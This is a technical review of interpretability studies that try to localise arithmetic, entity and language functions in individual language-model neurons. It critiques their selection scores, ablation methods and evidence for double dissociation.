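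Baeumel and colleagues tested the neurons for each digit by replacing their activations with those from another problem. Suppose the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and the activations of the units neurons come from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the model should answer 573. In Llama-3-8B, the answer changed as predicted in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were 24%, 15% and 34%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they tried seven thresholds for selecting neurons and reported the best one for each digit.

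The changes mostly affected the intended digit, but the sets of neurons were very large. In Llama-3-8B, Baeumel and colleagues found that, on average, about 60% of a layer's neurons belong to one of the digit groups. The result is therefore a much less precise localisation than the 28 neurons in layer 18.

Most of the tests avoided problems that involve carrying. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues again started with 347 + 231 = 578 but copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the neurons also passed on the carry, the answer would be 582. The model's answer shifted mainly towards 572, so the carry probably depends on other parts of the model.

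Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons are parts of these digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results was in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The 28 neurons fit this account only partly. Those with periods of 2, 5 or 10 depend only on the last digit of the sum, but those with a period of 20 also depend on the tens digit.

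The top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by only 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. This seems to conflict with the 70% overlap implied by *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, perhaps partly because the two studies measure different things. A neuron can affect the answers to both kinds of problem but distinguish digits clearly in only one. The sets of neurons also differ in size. The low overlap is therefore only weak evidence that addition and subtraction use separate neurons.

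### Operation, operands or result?

These studies don't show that any neuron tracks an operator across all operands. Most of the neurons track some combination of the operands, often a property of the result. Neuron 12439 responds to a range of results, and neuron 8887 responds to pairs of remainders. Some neurons track a single operand.

The model must represent the operator somewhere, since 12 + 4 and 12 − 4 have different answers. Nikankin and colleagues found an attention head in Llama-3-8B that copies information about the operator to the last token. That information could be in neurons that these searches missed. Feucht and colleagues, for example, selected neurons that write the answer, so they would have excluded a neuron that only signals "add" to later layers. The information could also be spread across many neurons that respond to numbers as well.

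A better search would vary the operator while keeping the operands the same, and then vary it while keeping the result the same. The problems 12 + 4, 20 − 4, 8 × 2 and 32 ÷ 2 all equal 16. A neuron that tracks the result should respond to all four in the same way. A neuron for addition should respond to 12 + 4 and to additions with other results, but not to the other three problems. It should also respond to "twelve plus four" and "four months after December", which require the same addition.

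## Are there neurons for one entity, whatever is asked about it?

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* looks for neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, whichever attribute the prompt mentions. Searches for relation neurons instead keep the operation fixed and vary the entity. The paper found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B with a strong and fairly specific influence on answers about an entity. It is less clear whether the model normally needs these neurons, and the evidence from other model families is much weaker.

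The paper calls them entity cells, after the "grandmother cells" of neuroscience. That idea began as a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025). In a 1969 lecture, Jerome Lettvin told students about a fictional surgeon who removed the brain cell that coded for a patient's mother, erasing all memory of her, and then went looking for grandmother cells. Real neurons can be less selective. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the best-known example, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

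### The stability score

The search used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", with the same 100 attributes for every entity, from "age" to "market share". Because the attribute comes before the name, a neuron's activation at the end of the name can depend on it. A neuron that tracks only the entity should have the same activation for every attribute.

To put all the neurons on one scale, the paper subtracted each neuron's mean activation on 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. This gives a standardised activation z. The stability score is then

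S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about one entity, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Squaring the mean lets strongly negative neurons score highly too. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the entity's candidate.

The made-up neurons below show how the score behaves on three prompts about Obama.

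| Neuron | z on the three prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 1.6 | 245 |
| B | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 16 | 55 |
| C | 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 | 2 | 0.008 | 490 |

Neuron A rightly ranks above B, whose activation depends heavily on the attribute. But C ranks above both, although it hardly responds to Obama. This could be a problem in practice, because the paper reports using two prompts per entity, despite its long list of attributes, and some of the model's roughly 530,000 neurons will have two nearly identical values by chance. Chance can't explain most of the results, though, because the same neuron came first for 190 of the 200 entities when the search was repeated in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model with further training to follow instructions.

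The score also doesn't compare one entity with another, so a neuron that responded equally to every name could rank first for all of them. This didn't happen, as the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons. But the top neuron for Obama could respond to a dozen other politicians and still rank first for him. The prompts pair every entity with the same attributes, so a two-way analysis of variance could easily check for this.

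The three pairs of entities that share a top neuron are Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the activations were read at that word. Madrid is a city and Atlético de Madrid is a football club, so neuron 10473 in layer 2 may well be responding to the word "Madrid" rather than to either entity. Similarly, the set includes the films *Cars*, *Frozen* and *Up*, and a neuron that is stable across prompts about *Cars* could be responding to cars in general rather than to the film.

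Of the 200 top neurons, 99.0% were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The other two, for *Power* and *Saw*, were in layers 22 and 27. The paper stresses that nothing in the architecture forces this pattern, and suggests that early layers form a representation of the entity's identity. However, the score may also favor early layers, because the activation at a name there has had little opportunity to absorb information from the words before it and so varies less with the attribute. The most stable neurons for any word might be in those layers, and running the same search on ordinary nouns would test this.

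### Negative ablation

The paper tested whether the model depends on a neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation by a factor α and lowering α in steps from 1 to −3. Setting α to 0 would be the usual zero ablation. A negative α reverses the neuron's effect, so the paper calls the method negative ablation.

It measured recall by the log probability of the correct answer, on a scale with the intact model at 1 and the same prompt with an unfamiliar name at the low end. The top neuron for Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. At α = −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump, the control, was still 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently.

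Of the 200 neurons, 131 caused a substantial loss specific to their entity without disrupting the model in general. They include 56 of the 82 neurons for places but only 26 of the 48 for people. The 69 failures include famous entities such as Berlin, Chicago, Italy and George Washington, and all 16 entities whose top neuron was in layer 0.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* presents this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but negative ablation does much more than remove a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 and an output vector v. Setting the activation to zero subtracts 5v from the residual stream. Setting α to −3 makes the activation −15, which subtracts 20v, and the neuron may never reach such a value on real text. If v points in a direction that the model associates with Obama, the intervention also cancels what other neurons have added in that direction, so the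 model could fail on questions that it would have answered correctly without the neuron.

The result is therefore good evidence that the neuron's output matters for Obama, and weaker evidence that the model depends on the neuron. Passing the test doesn't show that a neuron is specific to one entity, since neuron 10473 passed for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid.

### Switching a neuron on at a placeholder

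The opposite test activates a neuron when the entity is absent. The paper took questions from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities, and replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". In the chosen neuron's layer, it set the activations at X to their average over many entities. It then changed the one neuron to

m + α(v − m)

where m is the neuron's average over entities and v is now its activation when the prompt names Obama. With α = 1, the neuron takes the value it would have had for Obama. If the model then answers "Michelle", the neuron has been enough to direct it to a fact about him.

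This test covered the 131 entities that had passed negative ablation, with two questions about each. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The model answered only 109 of the 262 questions correctly when the name was present, so the paper compared three conditions on those 109.

| Activations at X | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average over entities | 1.8% |
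| Average, plus the matching neuron | 63.3% |
| Average, plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |

Activating the top five neurons instead of one worked for only one more entity. Under a separate criterion based on the probability of the answer, 74 of the 131 entities (37% of the original 200) passed with a single neuron.

The contrast with the wrong neuron is the most persuasive result in the paper, because it shows that the choice of neuron matters. The 63.3% probably overestimates how often a neuron works at its natural strength, because the paper tried nine values of α for each entity, up to 200, and reported the best. If a neuron's average were 0.1 and its value for Obama were 5, α = 200 would set it to about 980.

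The paper acknowledges that checking only the first token of an answer also makes it hard to distinguish recall from association. If the neuron for Japan made everything Japanese more likely, "Tokyo" could enter the top five without the model having looked up a capital. Asking several questions with different answers about each entity would address this, but the 109 questions cover 79 entities, so at most 30 entities could have been tested on both questions. Although the localisation prompts ask about a wide range of attributes, the injection test provides little evidence about whether the same neuron works whatever the question.

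The paper describes these neurons as access points and does not claim that they contain the facts. They move the model towards a state associated with the entity, which lets other parts of the network retrieve what they have stored. On this account, Obama's neuron only needs to make the model treat X as Obama, and doesn't need to encode his wife's name. This report discusses neurons that affect a single fact separately, along with editing.

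### Other forms of the name

To test whether neuron 10941 responds to the person or only to the token at the end of "Obama", the paper repeated the search with misspellings and other ways of writing the name. For most of them, the search found the same neuron. It also found one neuron in layer 2 for "FBI" and its expanded forms, and one in layer 1 for the name of Paris in several languages.

An acronym and the full name have different tokens, as do names in different scripts, so these neurons can't be detecting one fixed string. This is better evidence that they track an entity than stability across attributes is, but the detailed results cover only three entities. Madrid and its football club share a neuron, which suggests that other neurons on the list track a word instead of an entity. New York and New York City have different top neurons, though the names often refer to the same place.

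### Other models and less famous entities

The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with 123 neurons passing negative ablation in the instruction-tuned one. This shows that the neurons remain after further training, but it isn't an independent replication, since one model was made from the other. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer, the top neurons were again in early layers, but the causal evidence was weaker. The comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy in that model, so the paper showed London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

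Outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were spread more widely and tended to be in deeper layers. The next table gives the number of entities, out of 200, that passed each test. The injection test used the top five neurons.

| Model | Passed negative ablation | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
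| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 2.5% of the entities passed both tests. OLMo-7B did better, but reversing a neuron in that model also harmed answers about the control entity. When the form of the name changed, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of attempts in these four models. The paper suggests that Qwen's training data may explain the difference, but it didn't test this.

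All 200 entities are also well known. The paper started with countries, cities and famous people and then added the most popular remaining entities in PopQA, so the results don't show how often the method would work for an obscure village or a minor novelist. The method can't find a separate neuron for every named entity, because layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons and there are far more named people, places and works than that. Most entities would have to share neurons or depend on combinations of them.

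### How an earlier model looked up athletes

In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a very different conclusion by studying how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team narrowed the lookup down to MLP layers 2 to 6. For athletes whose first name and surname are one token each, these layers could tell American football, baseball and basketball players apart with 86% accuracy on a filtered set.

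The input to the five layers is roughly a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname. Neither name is enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan did. The layers therefore have to respond to the combination, and a single neuron could in principle do this by calculating

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is 1 when both names are present and 0 when only one is.

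The team's simplest hypothesis was that many neurons do something like this, each for a set of athletes, and that each neuron then contributes to every known fact about those athletes. If so, the neurons that matter for one fact about Michael Jordan should also matter for the others. To test this, the team found nine facts about him that the model knew. At the token "Jordan", they took each neuron in the five layers in turn, replaced its activation with its average over about 1,500 athletes, and recorded the change in the log probability of each correct answer.

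The neurons' effects on different facts about Jordan were almost uncorrelated. The one moderate correlation was between their effects on the year of his NBA draft and on the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years. So in this model, the neurons that mattered depended on what the prompt asked about Jordan.

Another test crossed first names with surnames. For each neuron, the team calculated

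E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation. This is the interaction between the two names, which is positive for a neuron that needs both. The team used it to estimate how much of the information about sport came from neurons that detected the combination themselves and passed the result straight to the attention head that reads the sport. The median was about 23%, so most of the work took several layers. The team was wary of relying on such a complicated measure, but a simpler test agreed with it: blocking the connections between the MLP layers also made the model worse.

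Neuron 6045 in layer 5 did stand out, as it was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, so the size of the damage depends heavily on the replacement value. But the neuron tracks baseball, an answer shared by hundreds of athletes, rather than any one athlete. It was also active on apparently unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links".

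Google DeepMind tentatively proposed that early layers turn each name into a distinctive pattern, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles other Michaels, and that later layers use this pattern to look up facts. The two stages were not cleanly separated, because the early layers already contained some information about each athlete's sport. The team considered its attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure.

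### Do the two results conflict?

The findings conflict if an entity cell is a neuron the model must use to recall any fact about the entity. If the model had such a neuron for Michael Jordan in layers 2 to 6, replacing its activation would have impaired recall of all nine facts, and the neuron would have stood out in every comparison. Google DeepMind examined the individual neurons' effects as well as the correlations and saw no such pattern.

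The two studies' results are compatible if an entity cell is only a neuron that can push the model strongly towards or away from an entity. Many neurons can take part in a lookup, and one of them may happen to write in a direction that the later layers associate with Obama. Exaggerating or reversing that neuron's activation would then have a large effect, even if replacing it with an ordinary value did little. The 2023 study replaced activations with ordinary values, while *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* mainly exaggerated or reversed them.

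The models also differ, and the results for OLMo, Llama and Mistral suggest that this matters a great deal. The choice of layers might matter too, since the search for Jordan's neurons did not cover layers 0 and 1, which contained 75 of the 200 top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the Michael Jordan test on Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. If replacing neuron 10941's activation with an average affected nine different facts, the case for an entity cell would be much stronger.

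### Evidence since April 2026

There seems to be no direct reply to the entity-cell paper or independent replication of it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* is the nearest thing to a check, and its 17 models include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It looked for the neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris and Einstein. Forcing one of these neurons to a fixed value made the output worse without bringing up the concept, but adding a direction that combined many coordinates did bring it up.

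Selectivity also shrank on new data. In one representative model, a neuron's average activation for its concept was about 6 standard deviations from its average for other text on the data used to choose it, but only about 2 on held-out data. Selectivity was lower for some concepts than for made-up ones. Choosing one neuron from hundreds of thousands can therefore make it look more selective than it is. This doesn't refute the injection result, because the two studies chose neurons differently, and a neutral prompt such as "My favourite" contains less that could activate a neuron for Paris than a question about X does.

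Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they ran the name through only some layers and replaced the activity in the skipped layers with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

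In Llama 3.1 8B, the processing at the name was complete by layer 4.6 on average, and in Qwen3 8B by layer 8.0. This agrees with the early location of entity cells. But the average path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding of the name, so no single layer did the whole lookup. In more than 80% of cases, Hochman and colleagues found a different set of layers that could produce the same answer. A neuron in layer 2 could start the process, but these models could often reach the fact another way. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a related result in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. No single early MLP layer had much effect on recall, although a block of early layers together was enough.

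Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the model forms an explicit identity for the entity while answering. They copied the activity at the end of the name into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model wrote out the full name. This worked at some point on the main path for only 12.9% of entities in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, even though the model had answered every question correctly. An identity may have been present in a form that the test couldn't detect. If not, these models usually retrieve facts about an entity without first forming an identity for it, and an entity cell would be one of several routes to those facts.

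## Does ablating the selected neurons remove only what it should?

The damage from ablating a neuron can depend heavily on the value that replaces its activation, as it did for Google DeepMind's baseball neuron. A convincing ablation experiment has to show that the damage comes from losing the operation or entity the neuron tracks, not from the replacement value, and that the model keeps its other abilities.

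### What to put in the activation's place

The example neuron in the section on prompts had an activation of 5 on "The capital of France is". The common types of ablation would change that activation to very different values.

| Ablation | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean over all nine prompts | 2.3 |
| Mean over the three prompts about France | 2 |
| Mean over the three prompts about capitals | 5 |
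| Resample from "The language of France is" | 1 |
| Resample from "The capital of Japan is" | 6 |

Zero ablation is the simplest type and often the most destructive. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that activations are seldom zero, so zeroing them can push the model into a state it doesn't normally reach. If performance then drops, we can't tell whether the neuron was important or the unusual state disrupted the model.

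Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 49 and 51 on every prompt. It carries almost no information about the prompt, but later layers have adapted to its steady contribution of about 50 times its output vector. Setting the activation to zero removes that contribution and could break the model, while setting it to its average of 50 changes almost nothing.

Mean ablation is less disruptive, but the average can still be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is +10 on half the prompts and −10 on the other half averages zero. Replacing many neurons' activations with their averages at once can also create a combination that no real prompt would produce.

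The average also depends on which prompts the researcher uses. If the researcher averages the example neuron's activation over capital prompts, the replacement value is 5, and the ablation has no effect on "The capital of France is". Replacing the activation with its average over prompts about France removes the neuron's information about the operation but keeps any information about the country.

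Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different prompt. The new value is one the neuron actually takes, and if all the replacements come from the same prompt, they are also consistent with each other. Hanna and colleagues prefer this method because it avoids unnatural activations. It may not avoid them completely, since the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt and the copied values may be inconsistent with it.

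Resampling also adds information from the source prompt. If the copied values come from "The capital of Japan is" and the model answers "Tokyo", its accuracy falls, but the cause may be the added information about Japan rather than the loss of the original information. A crossed design makes this easier to interpret because the researcher can choose a source prompt that changes only the operation or only the entity.

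### Fair comparison sets

Researchers usually compare the damage from ablating the selected set with the damage from ablating random sets of the same size. Each random set should also have as many neurons in each layer as the selected set. Otherwise, a difference in damage could be due to which layers were ablated rather than which neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, most of the entity cells were in the first six layers, while a random set drawn from the whole model would mostly contain neurons from later layers.

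The selected and random neurons should also have similar activity. Zeroing neuron i, with activation a_i and output vector v_i, removes a_i v_i from the residual stream, so the size of the change is |a_i| ‖v_i‖. If the selected neurons have activations of about 10, the random ones have activations of about 0.5, and the output vectors are equally long, then zeroing a selected neuron removes about 20 times as much. A better comparison pairs each selected neuron with an unselected one in the same layer whose contribution has about the same average size on the same prompts.

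One random set is also too few for comparison. If the selected neurons were no different from the others, there would still be a one in four chance that ablating them did more damage than ablating any of three random sets. Lowering that chance to one in 20 takes 19 random sets.

If the selected neurons pass these comparisons, they are unusually important, but they could be important for everything the model does. Researchers also need to test the ablated model on ordinary text and on tasks that shouldn't depend on those neurons. For operation neurons, the most informative comparison is with the entity neurons.

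### Which part of the answer did the model lose?

If ablation makes the model fail on "The capital of France is", the wrong answer often shows whether the model lost the operation or the entity, which the drop in accuracy doesn't show.

| Answer | Operation | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | right | right |
| French | wrong | right |
| Tokyo | right | wrong |
| the yen | wrong | wrong |

Fragments and nonsense belong in their own category because they suggest general damage. Nordfors avoided the problem by asking the model to name the pattern and the subject area separately, but a factual prompt has only one answer.

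Probabilities give a finer measure than counting answers. Consider only the nine correct answers in the example grid, and suppose that after ablation the model divides its probability between them like this:

- Paris: 32%
- French: 26%
- the euro: 24%
- each of the six answers about Japan and Brazil: 3%

The three capitals have a total probability of 38%, barely above the 33% expected by chance, so the model has almost lost the operation. The three answers about France total 82%, so it has mostly kept the entity. Accuracy would have shown only that the probability of "Paris" had fallen to 32%.

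This scoring needs entities with different answers. If the grid included Germany, "the euro" would no longer identify the country. The scoring also needs questions about every operation. A model that has lost the operation may treat every question as one about capitals, and a researcher who asked only about capitals would then see no damage.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a researcher scores operations and entities in this way before and after ablating each set of neurons. The made-up numbers below show how many percentage points each score dropped.

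| Ablated set | Operations | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Operation neurons | 30 | 8 |
| Entity neurons | 10 | 25 |

Ablating the operation neurons costs 22 more points on operations than on entities. Ablating the entity neurons costs 15 more points on entities than on operations. This pattern is a double dissociation, and the sum of the two differences measures the interaction between the ablated set and the tested function:

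(30 − 8) + (25 − 10) = 37

The first row alone would be weak evidence, because operations might be easier to disrupt than entities. In that case, ablating the entity neurons should also damage operations more. If ablating either set lowered scores by 30 points on operations and 8 on entities, the interaction would be (30 − 8) + (8 − 30) = 0.

But a positive interaction doesn't guarantee a double dissociation. Suppose ablating the operation neurons lowers the score by 50 points on operations and 10 on entities, while ablating the entity neurons lowers it by 20 on operations and 15 on entities. The interaction is (50 − 10) + (15 − 20) = 35, almost as large as before, but ablating the "entity" neurons now hurts operations more than entities.

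Comparing drops across a row assumes that a one-point drop is equally serious for operations and entities. Comparing down a column avoids this assumption. In the second example, the operations score still drops more when the operation neurons are ablated (50 points against 20), and the entities score drops more when the entity neurons are ablated (15 against 10). But column comparisons can mislead if ablating one set does more damage overall. The evidence is strongest when both comparisons hold, as in the first example.

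Random sets can also correct for a difference in how easily the two functions break. Suppose that in the first example, ablating a random set causes drops of 6 points on operations and 2 on entities. Subtracting these leaves drops of 24 and 6 for the operation neurons, and 4 and 23 for the entity neurons. The two row differences are now 18 and 19, which still add up to 37, but the operation neurons no longer look more specific than the entity neurons.

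The interaction is also easier to detect than the double dissociation. If the errors in the four original drops are independent, with a standard error of 4 points each, the interaction has a standard error of 8 points, so it is 4.6 standard errors above zero. The smaller row difference, 15, is only 2.7 standard errors above zero. A small study may therefore find a clear interaction without establishing both halves of the double dissociation.

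### Localisers borrowed from neuroscience

Most of the relevant experiments are about broader functions, such as language and reasoning, rather than operations and entities. Several adapt the functional localiser, a method neuroscientists use to find brain regions that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to another.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for units that respond to language. They showed models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They used Welch's t to compare the size of each unit's activation on the sentences and the non-words, and kept the top 1% of units, which is about 1,310 of 131,072 in LLaMA-3-8B.

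Removing these units badly damaged the models' language. Before the ablation, models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" and LLaMA-3.1-8B produced strings such as "_of_An_O_of". Removing the same number of random units usually left the sentence intact. Averaged over 10 models, removing only the top 0.125% of units had a large effect on three language benchmarks (0.8 standard deviations), while removing random units had a small one (0.1).

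This is a single dissociation at best. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it can't do any task given in words. They also looked for units for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs, with mixed results. In three of the 10 models, removing the reasoning units lowered performance on hard mathematics problems more than removing random units did. The corresponding test for beliefs worked in four.

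Hanna and colleagues argue that outlier units could explain the result for language. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these large activations imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser selected these units, zeroing them would severely harm performance whether or not they had anything to do with language.

The objection's claim about selection is not obviously right, because Welch's t corrects for a unit's scale, so large activations alone don't get a unit selected. Its claim about damage is harder to dismiss, because ablating a few outliers among the 1,310 units could cause most of the damage, and a random set drawn from the whole model would probably miss them. Comparing the selected units with random sets matched on activity would settle the question.

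*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), a later study of grammar, includes a control that bears on the first claim, although it isn't a direct reply. Greta Tuckute worked on both this study and the language study. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localiser separately on two halves of the data. If the localiser favoured outliers whatever the contrast, it should have found many of the same units in both halves. The two sets shared only 1.03% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance and 63–95% for real grammatical contrasts.

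Outliers therefore don't get selected when there is no real contrast to find. But some may still respond to a real contrast, and the control doesn't test the effect of setting them to zero.

### When low-activation units do more damage

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the weaker localisers more thoroughly, and the results were worse. Badr AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf worked on both this paper and the earlier language study. The tests covered 11 language models and five models that also process images. The social localiser contrasted 10 stories about someone's false belief with 10 about an outdated photograph or map. The mathematical one contrasted hard and easy arithmetic.

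They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random sets of units and from zeroing the 1% of units with the lowest activation. On social and mathematical benchmarks, removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the random or low-activation units. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the low-activation units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones.

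A unit with low activation is not necessarily inactive. If the bottom 1% included units with large negative values, setting them to zero would also be a large change. Such units can carry information, as the English neurons with negative averages show. Either way, the ranking failed to identify the units that mattered most for the task.

On all three social benchmarks, removing the "mathematical" units lowered accuracy more than removing the "social" units did. The comparison between the two localisers (the column comparison in the double dissociation table) therefore failed too.

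Both localisers had weaknesses that might explain this. The arithmetic localiser contrasted hard sums with easy ones, so it finds units that respond to difficulty and may miss units that are essential for both. The social localiser used only 20 stories, and even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, the top 1% would have t scores above about 2.6 by chance. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stimuli and looking at activations inside each layer as well as at its output.

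### How large can the ablated set be?

The grammar study shows how quickly an ablation can lose specificity. Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined 67 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, such as subject-verb agreement, in seven models. For each pattern, they selected units of the residual stream using 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and measured how often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in another 500 pairs. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

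| Units set to zero | Selected units | Random units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 1.2 |

At 0.5%, the selected units did more than five times as much damage as random ones, but at 5%, ablating any units would have caused most of the damage. A researcher who tested only the larger set and left out the random comparison might have reported the 15-point drop as the strongest result. It is safer to report results for several set sizes and to base any claim about specificity on the smaller ones.

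Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With 1% of units removed, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five. In DeepSeek-7B it fell by 0.8 points, less than the average drop from removing random units across the seven models.

Mean ablation narrowed the gap between the selected and random units, with drops of 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for the random ones at 1%. This doesn't necessarily mean that zeroing caused the original result, because the study describes using a single mean over all units in all layers rather than one for each unit. In five models this mean was almost zero, so mean ablation was nearly the same as zeroing. The additional damage from random units probably came from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. An average over other units can be further from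 a unit's normal value than zero is.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether ablation caused larger drops for patterns where the localiser more consistently found the same units in both halves of the data. They found no significant relationship (r = 0.16), so a localiser can repeatedly find the same units even if they are not especially important to the model.

The study tested each set of units only on its own grammatical pattern. Showing a double dissociation would also require testing each set on the other patterns. For some pairs of patterns, a dissociation would be nearly impossible. Two tests of agreement between determiners and nouns (as in "this hat" and "these hats") shared 86% of their units, because they differ only in which of the two words is wrong. This overlap doesn't count against localisation, since both tests require the same operation. Researchers therefore have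 to decide which functions should be separate before they look for a dissociation.

### Chinese and English

The August 2026 audit *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* illustrates the difference between an interaction and a double dissociation. The audit looked for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. It ranked neurons by multiplying activation by gradient, set the top ones to zero, and measured how much the model's loss increased on 44 new sentences in each language.

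Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. The interaction was still significantly positive in all 17.

Llama-3.1-70B may be an example. Ablating its Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.8 more than the loss on English. Ablating its English neurons also raised the Chinese loss more, by 4.2. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6. If any damage of this kind raised the Chinese loss by 6.5 more than the English loss, each set would have a specific effect of 2.3 on its own language. The English neurons may therefore be somewhat specific to English, but this can't be seen by comparing the two losses after ablating them, because Chinese is so much easier to disrupt.

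The result also depends on how the audit ranked the neurons. Multiplying activation by gradient may select many neurons that the model needs for both languages. When the audit instead ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, it found significant effects for Chinese in seven of nine models and for English also in seven. The paper says that the asymmetry "flips", but the counts are equal, so "disappears" is more accurate. At least five of the nine models must have shown both effects, a higher proportion than five of 17.

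The audit concludes that the double dissociation is not robust, which is a fair claim about typical models. The interaction in every model is still evidence that the two sets of neurons do somewhat different things. The audit used zero ablation and recommends checking further with mean ablation and more sentences.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that ablating neurons can have specific effects. The study used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning.

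For every problem, they wrote an alternative with a different correct answer, such as "86 + 16" for "86 + 15". Each MLP neuron's score was the difference between its activations on the two problems, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. They kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

In the ablation test, the researchers replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on a problem from a different task. The replacement values came from the alternative version of that problem. They cite Hanna and colleagues' criticism of zero ablation as the reason for using this method. Two of the researchers, Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko, had worked on the grammar study that used zeroing. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

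| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues report that the column comparison also holds, with performance on each domain's tasks falling much more after ablating that domain's neurons than after ablating another domain's. The pattern was similar with mean ablation, zero ablation and other set sizes. The sets for different domains are good controls for each other because they are the same size, each matters for some task, and most of their neurons are in the same middle and late layers, although the language neurons also appear in early ones.

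Over all pairs of tasks, the average drop was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 between domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs because it has the most tasks. Giving each domain equal weight lowers that average to about 19 points. The difference between within-domain and between-domain drops is still large, but the effect for social reasoning is much weaker than the 25.9-point average.

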